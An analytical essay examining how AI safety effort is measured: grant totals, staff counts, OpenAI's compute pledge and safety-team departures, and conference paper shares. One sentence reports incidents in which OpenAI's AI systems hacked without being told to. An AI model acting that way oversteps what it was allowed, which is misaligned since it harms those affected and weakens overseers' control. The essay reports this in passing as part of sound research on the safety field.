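If the funder paid every grant in two equal parts, one in the year of the commitment and one the year after, its payments would be $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. The 2026 payments would be a third lower than that year's commitments, and payments would grow 2.6-fold, compared with 2.85-fold for commitments. The ratio of payments to capital expenditure would still rise, by 48%, and the ratio to revenue would still fall, by 26%.

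Payments also lag when commitments fall. If the funder made no new commitments in 2027, its grantees would still receive $500 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2025. A chart of commitments would show a fall to zero, while a chart of payments would show a moderate decline from a record year. Commitments are therefore better for spotting early signs that a funder is losing interest, and payments are better for measuring how much safety work is going on.

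A comparison that counts promised safety funding should also count promised AI spending. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. Those sums cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with one year of grants. But they show that the AI industry has also promised far more than it has paid, so comparing safety commitments with actual AI spending makes safety's relative share look larger than it is.

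### One dominant funder

McAleese counted $111.2 million from all the sources he could find for 2024, and Open Philanthropy provided 57% of it. The next largest sources were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with $13.2 million; the US National Science Foundation, with $10 million; and a one-off OpenAI program, with $9.9 million.

Because of this concentration, trends in safety grants largely reflect one organization's decisions. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, makes up about 16% of the expected total for 2026.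 The funder says it is moving faster partly because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon, but easier approval would raise the total even if concern about AI had not changed.

It also makes double counting easy. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation set aside for safety research in 2023 and 2024, and about half of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers. Adding up each funder's grants would count the same dollars twice, so McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund.

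Total funding for the field can stay flat even when one funder gives more. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy's grants rose 38% between 2023 and 2024, from $46 million to $63.6 million. Over the same period, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund's fell from $4.3 million to $4 million. The combined total for the three funders went from about $80 million to about $81 million.

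Meanwhile, AI venture investment rose by 75% in the Crunchbase series, the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled, and all four big technology companies increased their capital expenditure on data centers. Philanthropic safety money therefore shrank in 2024 relative to all three measures. The claim that safety is losing ground was much better supported then than it is after the growth of 2025 and 2026.

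### Governments, companies and investors

Philanthropic grants are the easiest AI safety funding to count because foundations publish them. Other sources may be larger, but estimates of them are much less reliable.

Government funding comes in large, irregular amounts. Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce was worth about $125 million, more than the total McAleese counted for 2024. Safety funding fell sharply in 2024 if the whole sum is counted in 2023, but not if it is spread over five years. Other public programs again raise the question of what counts as safety funding. In 2022, Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students, but "responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of several priority areas, alongside health, defense and agriculture.

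McAleese's best guess for academic research not funded by the main safety philanthropies is $1 million a year, within a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The top of that range is almost 300 times the bottom, so universities could have contributed as much as Open Philanthropy in 2024 or a negligible amount.

The most important missing number is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. McAleese estimated it for 2023 by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. He estimated that OpenAI and DeepMind each had 5 to 20 safety researchers, Anthropic had 10 to 40, and the smaller company Conjecture had 5 to 15. This gave a total of about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, since companies spend far more than nonprofits on computing power.

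McAleese's 2023 estimate of $32 million for in-house spending is now badly out of date, and updating it could change the comparison more than any other correction. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent 1% of their August 2026 revenue on safety, that would be $1.05 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit. In-house spending may still not have grown enough to reverse the fall in safety money relative to revenue. Adding that estimate to the 2024 grants gives $200 million, or 3.1% of the two companies' revenue. To keep total safety money at 3.1% in 2026, in-house spending would have had to reach about $2.2 billion, roughly 70 times the 2023 estimate. That is conceivable if computing power is included, but no company has published a figure that would settle the question.

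Venture investment can far exceed all other safety funding if it is included in the numerator. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 with the stated aim of building superhuman AI safely, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. Counting this as safety money would multiply the 2026 total by six and raise that total to 5.7% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, higher than any figure in the table. Anthropic also describes itself as a safety company, and it raised 19 times as much in nine months.

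Counting whole companies this way makes the "safety" label depend mostly on how companies describe themselves. It seems better to include only the part of their budgets that pays for safety research, even though that part is unknown. Also, when a company's fundraising is included in both the numerator and the venture total, that row of the table partly measures a share of venture funding rather than a ratio between two separate amounts.

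### When safety funding really fell

The clearest fall in safety funding came just before the AI boom. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022, and McAleese estimates that it had granted about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August.

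FTX's bankruptcy reduced funding in dollars, but the drop had nothing to do with people getting used to AI. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks later. A series that begins in 2023 will therefore show faster growth since ChatGPT than one that begins in 2022, because the 2022 figures include several months of FTX money that was gone by the time the boom began. This difference is due entirely to events in the cryptocurrency market.

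The ratio of safety grants to revenue was bound to fall after 2022, because revenue started so close to zero that almost anything would have shrunk relative to it. OpenAI, which was about to start the boom, had very little to sell yet and reportedly earned $28 million that year, less than the FTX Future Fund alone granted for safety. To keep pace with OpenAI's revenue, safety grants would have had to grow more than a thousand-fold in four years.

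Grants from smaller funds have fallen during the boom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants fell from about $30 million in 2023 to $13.2 million in 2024. The fund has said it plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, which would return it to roughly its 2023 level. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to distribute $8.4 million across all its causes in 2024 but gave only $5.4 million, of which about $4 million was for AI safety. An independent researcher who depended on these two funds could reasonably have felt that funding was shrinking, even though the field's largest funder was expanding.

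Cryptocurrency also produced the largest distortion in the other direction, through a donation worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. McAleese left it out of his chart of yearly funding, and he estimated that the institute granted only about $5 million for AI safety in 2024. Counting the donation in full in 2021 would make that year's funding exceed 2024 and 2025 combined on Coefficient Giving's figures, and safety funding would appear to have been in a long slump until 2026. Leaving it out is the better choice because the money doesn't fund research until it is spent.

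Over a longer period, AI safety spending has clearly grown. McAleese cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and his figure for 2024 is $111.2 million, an increase of roughly 43% a year. By his count, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety from its founding in 2017 until he wrote. Coefficient Giving committed more than that in August 2026, though it used its own, broader definition of AI safety.

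### "10,000 to 1"

People often sum up the imbalance with a round number, such as the claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety. For Coefficient Giving alone in 2024, the figures above give ratios from 39 to 1 (OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue over the funder's own total) to about 3,900 to 1 (capital expenditure over McAleese's count for the same funder), a hundredfold difference.

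Every yearly ratio in the table is well below 10,000 to 1. Capital expenditure was about 1,500 times Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2024 and 1,200 times in 2025, and should be about 730 times in 2026. Adding other safety funders would lower these ratios, and adding other companies' AI spending would raise them.

Mixing periods makes the ratio of AI spending to safety spending much larger. The $7 trillion that Axios reported as expected AI spending over five years is 7,000 times Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 and 20,000 times its commitments for 2025, but both ratios divide five years of AI spending by one year of commitments. Using an old safety figure with a newer AI figure also inflates the ratio. For the four companies' capital expenditure in 2026 to be 10,000 times safety spending, the whole world would have to spend only $73 million on AI safety, which is about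 the size of Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research.

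## Staff and computing power

Most safety grants ultimately pay for salaries, so growth in grants should eventually increase the number of people working on AI safety. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

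The two totals imply growth of about 40% a year. Technical staff doubled, growing 26% a year, and non-technical staff grew fivefold, or 71% a year. McAleese's own growth rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. He fitted curves to yearly totals going back to 2010. His rates are lower partly because this longer period includes a decade of slow growth, but mainly because of how he filled in the earlier years.

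### How the count works

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made what he calls an intuitive guess about the number of FTEs at each. His list has 70 technical organizations, three of which have closed, and 49 non-technical ones.

Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one academic objected that it measures the number of people at AI safety organizations, which leaves out, for example, university researchers who work on safety but belong to no such organization. McAleese agreed. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center in Cambridge, thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for the center worked on the risks of advanced AI.

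Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as he discovers organizations he had missed, and suggested that the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate of 600 technical staff, or 900 to 1,200. The growth rate would be unaffected if he had undercounted 2022 by the same percentage, but there is no particular reason to think he did.

The larger problem for growth rates is that McAleese assigns each organization its present size in every year since its founding. He lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety FTEs, so his estimates include all 30 from 2010, the year it was founded. He conceded to one reader that his figure for 2015 was too high for this reason.

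Under this method, the growth rate changes only when organizations are founded or close, so hiring by existing organizations never counts as growth. If every organization on the list doubled its safety staff tomorrow, the totals for all earlier years would also double, and the growth rate would stay the same.

Adding up McAleese's technical list by founding year gives 386 FTEs in 2022, 522 in 2023, 605 in 2024 (including three groups that closed that year) and 604 in 2025. One reader thought the curve was starting to flatten. McAleese replied, correctly, that 2025 was not over, so he could not yet include all of that year's new organizations. But his method would also show no growth in any year without new organizations, however many people the existing ones hired, so the flattening is not evidence that people were losing interest in AI safety.

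Doing the same for the non-technical list gives 294 FTEs in 2022, almost three times McAleese's estimate at the time. Three research centers founded before 2020 account for 85 of them. Together, the two lists imply that safety staff grew from about 680 in 2022 to 1,090 in 2025, or 17% a year.

The 40% figure is probably too high, because some of the increase comes from a more thorough search. The 17% figure is probably too low, because organizations that existed in 2022 have hired since then. The true rate is likely between the two.

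Government bodies account for 135 of the 700 FTEs added since 2022, or 19%. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American institute, none of which existed in 2022. The count predates Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants, so it does not show how many people those grants have paid for.

### Growth compared with capabilities staff

One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 30% to 40% a year. The table shows how three years of growth at those rates would affect the ratio of safety to capabilities staff.

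| Measure of safety staff | Growth per year | Change in ratio if capabilities staff grow 30% a year | Change in ratio if they grow 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, published totals | 40% | Up 25% | Unchanged |
| Technical staff, published totals | 26% | Down 9% | Down 27% |
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 21% | Down 19% | Down 35% |
| All staff, 2025 lists projected back | 17% | Down 27% | Down 41% |

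Safety staff kept up with capabilities staff only in the published totals, and only when policy and advocacy are included. For technical research alone, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff fell on every line of the table. But the capabilities figure is a rough guess, based partly on the total headcounts of AI companies, which include many people who do no research.

The technical figures also depend on low counts for the largest companies. McAleese lists 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, 90 in all. One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese said he had looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that he might be underestimating such fast-growing companies. He also leaves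 out staff who work on safety only part of the time.

If the four companies really had three times as many safety researchers in 2025 and McAleese's estimate for 2022 was right, technical safety staff grew by about 38% a year, not 26%. That is near the top of the range for capabilities staff. The comparison for the whole field therefore depends heavily on these four companies' safety headcounts, which they could easily publish.

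### Headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Total headcounts are easier to find than the sizes of safety teams. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. In March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify that report.

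Anthropic had to disclose its headcount when it prepared to go public. It grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | | 940 |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | |
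| September 2026 | | 5,300 |

Anthropic's headcount in late 2023 is uncertain. Fortune reported fewer than 200 employees, but the figure of 300 seems more likely because, according to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year.

On these figures, each year since 2023 OpenAI's headcount has more than doubled and Anthropic's has roughly tripled. Both have grown much faster than any estimate for the safety field as a whole. A safety team of 10 at Anthropic at the start of 2023 would have needed to grow to more than 600 people by September 2026 to remain the same share of the company's staff.

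Comparing safety staff with revenue instead of headcount would make the decline look much steeper. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the following year. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, compares the later figure with $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia. If safety researchers had stayed a constant share of Anthropic's staff, their number per dollar of revenue would still have fallen by 79%.

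Headcounts at different companies are also not directly comparable. For Google, Epoch AI counts only the staff of Google DeepMind, which leaves out many people in supporting roles whose counterparts at OpenAI are included. Most AI companies pay outside firms to label the data that their models learn from, but xAI hires labelers itself. Its safety team is therefore a smaller share of its staff than if it outsourced the labeling, even though the amount of safety research would be the same.

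### Sales hiring and the composition effect

Much of the recent hiring at leading AI companies is for work other than research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the companies' open roles in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

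OpenAI had 21 open roles in chip development, 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, including about 50 in research. But a single posting can lead to ten hires or none, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings show which roles a company wants to fill rather than who already works there. Their research category also does not separate safety from capabilities.

Still, if hiring roughly follows the postings, researchers are becoming a smaller part of both companies. This can lower safety's share of all staff even when its share of every department is rising. The following figures for a company are invented.

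| | Safety staff before | Safety staff after |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |
| Other staff | 1 of 100 (1%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| All staff | 21 of 200 (10.5%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

The share of staff who work on safety rises among researchers and among other staff, but falls by almost half across the whole company. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when one combines the groups. It happens here because researchers, who are much more likely to work on safety, go from half of the company to a fifth.

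If researchers had remained half of the staff, the new shares of 22.5% and 1.5% would have raised safety to 12% of the company, 1.5 percentage points more than before. The change in the mix of staff lowered it by 6.3 points, from 12% to 5.7%.

The share of researchers who work on safety is the better measure of whether the company's research is turning away from safety, because hiring 600 salespeople doesn't take anyone off a safety project. The share of all staff may be a better guide to the company's internal politics. A company where most people depend on sales may be less willing to delay a product over a safety concern, even if its safety team has more than doubled.

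McAleese's figure of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic is doubtful. If correct, they would be 1.7% of the roughly 2,300 people who worked there in late 2025, according to Fortune. Their share of Anthropic's researchers is unknown because the company does not publish how many researchers it has.

### Falling safety staff at OpenAI

The best-documented fall in safety staff at a leading company happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune in August that departures that year had reduced the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said that people had given up individually rather than leaving in a coordinated walkout. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and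 safest AI systems.

If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, this group shrank by almost half while the company was growing quickly, so its share of staff fell too. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023. To make up the same share of OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March 2026, the group would have needed about 175 people. His figures for the group are one former employee's estimate, however, and depend on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety.

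McAleese lists 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI in 2025 and assigns the company the same number for every year since 2016, so his curve does not show the fall caused by the 2024 departures.

The departures also did less damage to the field than to OpenAI. Jan Leike had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. When a researcher moves between companies, the field's total number of FTEs stays the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a similar case. McAleese's technical list shows it closing in 2024 with 10 FTEs, but his non-technical list includes it with 5 people working on advocacy.

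OpenAI has also closed several safety teams, which is not the same as cutting safety staff:

- In May 2024 it dissolved the superalignment team after Leike and his co-leader, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left. The company said that it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research.
- In October 2024 it closed its AGI readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research elsewhere, and other members moved to different teams.
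- In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people and gave them other jobs. It described this as a routine reorganization.

People who moved to other teams may have continued to work on safety, so adding up the members of the closed teams would overstate the loss. It might also count people twice if they moved from one closed team to another. But a safety researcher who joins a product team may have less freedom to work on problems that will matter only for future models.

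More departures followed in 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team before becoming OpenAI's chief futurist, left in July, as did Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) that at least 11 senior people had left since April, including the heads of the company's video and science projects. Turnover was evidently high outside safety too, so the loss of two safety leaders does not show that safety's share of staff fell.

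OpenAI also dismissed three experts, accusing them of a breach of trust, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI feuert drei Mitarbeiter nach KI-Enthüllungen* (2026). They had worked on the aftermath of incidents in which the company's AI systems had hacked without being told to. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers expect the dismissals to make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, the remaining staff will be less effective, even though their number has hardly changed.

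### Computing power and the 20% pledge

Headcounts don't measure spending on computing power, which is now a larger expense than staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes. If a safety team had 5% of the personnel budget but only 1% of the computing budget, its share of the two combined would be about 2%. However, much of the computing power is used to run models for paying customers, so the team's share of research computing power could be considerably higher than 1%.

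Companies rarely make promises about how they will divide their computing power, but OpenAI did in July 2023. When it announced the superalignment team, it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the team's work over the next four years. People often shorten this to "20% of OpenAI's computing power", which is a much larger promise because it would include computing power secured after July 2023.

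In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 chips when it makes the pledge. It sets aside 20 of them for safety for four years and triples its total number of chips every year.

| Years after the pledge | Total chips | Safety chips under the pledge | Safety's share | Safety chips needed for 20% of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 180 |
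| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% | 540 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.25% | 1,620 |

The company keeps its promise in full, but over four years safety's share of its computing power falls from 20% to 0.25%. A pledge to keep that share at 20% would require 81 times as many chips by then.

OpenAI's wording was ambiguous in other ways. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. And 20% "over the next four years" could mean a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, as in the table, or the total computing power that all of those chips could supply in a fifth of that time, which is the same amount. It could also mean one year's use of a fifth of the chips, spread over four years, which would give the team in the example an average of only five chips at a time.

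About half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never came close to receiving the promised 20%. They said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

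These accounts suggest a shortfall in the absolute amount of computing power provided. The growth of OpenAI's total computing power cannot explain it, because the pledge was for a fixed amount. The accounts do not strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years run until July 2027 and the company could in theory have planned to provide most of the computing power near the end. But it dissolved the team after less than one year, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the pledge it has kept without figures on how much computing power its other safety researchers have received since then.

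## Research papers: a share that stood still or rose many times over

AI companies rarely reveal how they divide their computing power, but most research papers are public, so anyone can count how many deal with safety. The counts seem to contradict each other. In one, safety makes up about 2% of AI research, while in another its share rose 25-fold in seven years.

According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. To keep a constant share of those papers, a field had to publish about ten times as many in 2024 as in 2014.

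### Four counts

ETO counts work meant to make AI systems behave as intended in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias and making models robust to unusual or malicious inputs. Staff labeled a sample of articles, and ETO then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to label a much larger set. It kept only rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. Finally, it trained a classifier on these rough labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

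*Brainrot*, from May 2026, also uses a broad definition. It covers the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the main conferences on language processing. It counts papers whose titles or abstracts contain words such as "harm", "risk" or "jailbreak", or terms for narrower topics such as toxicity and misinformation. The researchers refined their search terms by reviewing the results, but there were too many papers to check each one by hand.

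Two other counts define AI safety narrowly, roughly as the study of how to understand, align and secure highly capable AI systems to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model sorted 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

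*Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, sorts 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics, into nearly the same four classes. A language model first screened all the papers and kept any that might be about safety. A second pass removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

| Count | Papers covered | Definition of safety | Method | Safety's share |
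|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI articles in English, 2018 to 2023 | Broad | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| *Brainrot* | Machine-learning and language conferences | Broad | Keywords | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences | Narrow | Language model, one pass | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten conferences | Narrow | Language model, two passes | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

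### Why the results differ

ETO's figures are good evidence that safety's share of AI research is small, but weak evidence that it stayed constant, because ETO gives one rounded percentage for the whole period and no yearly figures. The previous edition, for 2017 to 2022, also gave 2%, but the two periods overlap in five of their six years, so the results could hardly have differed much.

Safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, so their share of AI research was flat only if total AI research also quadrupled. If total research only doubled, safety's share could have risen from about 1.3% to 2.6% and still averaged 2%.

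The two sources also cover very different numbers of papers. If 45,000 safety articles are about 2% of the total, ETO's database contains roughly two million AI articles from those six years. The ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* accepted only 10,736 papers in 2023, of which 160 were about safety. Safety's share at these conferences could therefore have risen many times over without noticeably changing its share of the whole literature.

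Even within ETO's data, growth varies widely by country. In its newer tables, ETO reports that safety articles grew from 2019 to 2024 by 66% at American institutions, 365% at Chinese ones and 1,481% at Indian ones, which started from a very small base. These tables don't give safety's share of all AI research.

The two measures also cover different years. ETO's 2% figure stops at 2023, when safety's share at the ten conferences was still only 1.5%. The conference share reached 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Most of the rise at the conferences happened after the period ETO's figure covers, so the two results do not conflict.

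A single dataset shows the effect of the definition most clearly. *Whose Safety?* also counted papers on AI ethics, including discrimination and privacy, and found 318 in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. Across the same conferences and years, and with the same classifier, safety papers alone rose 13-fold as a share of accepted papers, while safety and ethics papers together rose 2.4-fold, from 5.1% to 12.4%.

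This also explains why the share in *Brainrot* rose by only a third. In 2022, the share was 9% under the paper's broad definition, but safety in the narrow sense was only about 1% of papers at the three machine-learning conferences. Most of the 9% was therefore older kinds of work, such as research on fairness and factual accuracy. The share of narrow safety research then grew about sixfold, but the rest of the broad category grew no faster than the conferences did.

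The choice of classifier can change the growth rate just as much. In *Whose Safety?*, safety's share each year was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher after the first pass than after the second. The researchers take this steady difference as evidence that the upward trend is real, and the share does rise by nearly the same number of percentage points in both passes. But the starting share is so small that adding 1.5 points to the first and last years' shares turns a 13-fold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from about 2% to 8%.

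### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing years within the same count is fair because the definition and method stay the same. The two narrow counts are also similar enough to compare with each other in the same year.

| Year | Three machine-learning conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
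| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |

The shares agree closely, though the second count has many more safety papers because it covers more conferences. Both counts use similar definitions and language models from the same company, DeepSeek, so they could easily contain the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. As a check, *Whose Safety?* also ran a Google model on samples of its papers. The two models agreed on 98% of the decisions about which papers to keep in the first pass and 85% in the second.

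Two counts can also give similar shares while including largely different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for keywords, then used a language model to confirm the matches. They classified 2,874 papers, or 2.8%, as purely about safety. *Whose Safety?* reported 3.1% for the same six years, although Roytburg and Miller did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

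But when *Whose Safety?* matched the two datasets by title, only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers were in its own safety class, while 31% were in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. Some of the general machine learning papers use "safety" in another sense, for example for methods that make a learning system act cautiously.

Mixing two counts is as misleading here as it is with grants. Safety's share would seem to fall by almost a third from 9% in 2022 (*Brainrot*) to 6.4% in 2025 (*Whose Safety?*), or to rise almost 25-fold from 0.5% in 2020 (*Whose Safety?*) to 12% in 2025 (*Brainrot*). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The total of 999 safety papers is therefore too low for a full year, but the omission probably has little effect on the 8.3% share, since the three conferences have similar shares.

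The same count of safety papers can show a rising or falling trend, depending on the denominator. *Brainrot* found that papers on generative AI increased from about 900 in 2022 to 9,000 in 2025, while safety papers increased from about 600 to just over 2,000. Safety papers therefore rose as a share of all papers but fell by about two-thirds relative to generative AI papers. Safety papers by the narrow definition probably kept up with generative AI papers, since their number at the three machine-learning conferences grew about 15-fold over the same years.

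### Safety organizations publish more but have a smaller share

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also counted the safety papers connected to known safety organizations, training programs or funders. The researchers searched each paper for the names of these groups, then had a language model check whether the paper credited them or only mentioned them. The count was 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026.

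| Connected to a safety organization or funder | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 5 | 150 | 30-fold rise |
| Share of safety papers | 56% | 16% | Fell by 72% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.2% | 1.3% | Nearly sevenfold rise |

The dedicated organizations' share of machine learning papers rose, but their share of safety papers fell. It fell because many other researchers had started working on safety, and their output grew even faster than the organizations' did, from 4 safety papers to 804.

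The decline does not depend on the very small base of nine papers. Over all years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found connections to safety organizations for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers, which implies about a third for 2020 to 2025. The researchers estimate that their search missed about 10% of connections, and they could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers. If all 45 were connected to safety organizations, the share for 2026 would still be only 20%.

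Each organization's count depends on how one assigns credit for a paper. Under the researchers' rules, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, but its staff were authors on 107.

McAleese's staff estimates cover people at safety organizations, so they leave out many of the researchers who wrote those 804 papers. This may be one reason the number of papers has grown so much faster than the number of staff.

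### Work that improves both safety and capability

All four counts require a distinction between safety and capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the hardest cases to classify. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, and it can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. But it also makes models more useful, because it can teach them to follow ordinary instructions better.

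*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 (39%) were about improving human feedback, including work on using AI models to judge other models' answers and on having two models debate so that a person can judge difficult questions. Someone who regards all 31 as capability research would count only 49 safety papers.

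Some of the human-feedback papers are about how people can supervise models whose work they no longer fully understand, a problem that matters mainly for safety. Others are closer to product development. The true number of safety papers therefore lies between the count that includes all the human-feedback papers and the count that includes none.

In *Whose Safety?*, 398 of the 2,182 safety papers are about training models to behave as intended. Leaving them out would reduce safety's share over the whole period by about a fifth, but the share would still have grown. Even if all 398 had appeared in 2025, the remaining safety papers would be 4.4% of that year's total, nine times the share in 2020.

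Work can also move into the safety category just because researchers apply it to a different kind of model. *Whose Safety?* classifies attacks on image-recognition models as reliability research, but attacks on language models as safety research. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore add to the safety count without really changing fields. This probably happened often, since generative AI grew from about 15% to 50% of conference papers in three years.

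*Whose Safety?* includes 549 safety papers on attacks and robustness to them, and 398 on training. In the worst case, if all of these had appeared in 2025, the remaining safety papers from that year would still be 1.7% of all its papers, more than three times the 2020 share. Excluding these two categories could therefore greatly reduce the measured growth, but could not eliminate it.

### Do safety labels overstate the effort?

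Some people who follow the field think most papers labeled as safety do little to make AI safer. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers and collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read those it was confident were about safety. The resulting database contains nearly 4,000 papers, and the piece judges most of them insubstantial. It suggests this is because academics build careers by publishing novel papers that other academics cite, whether or not the work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

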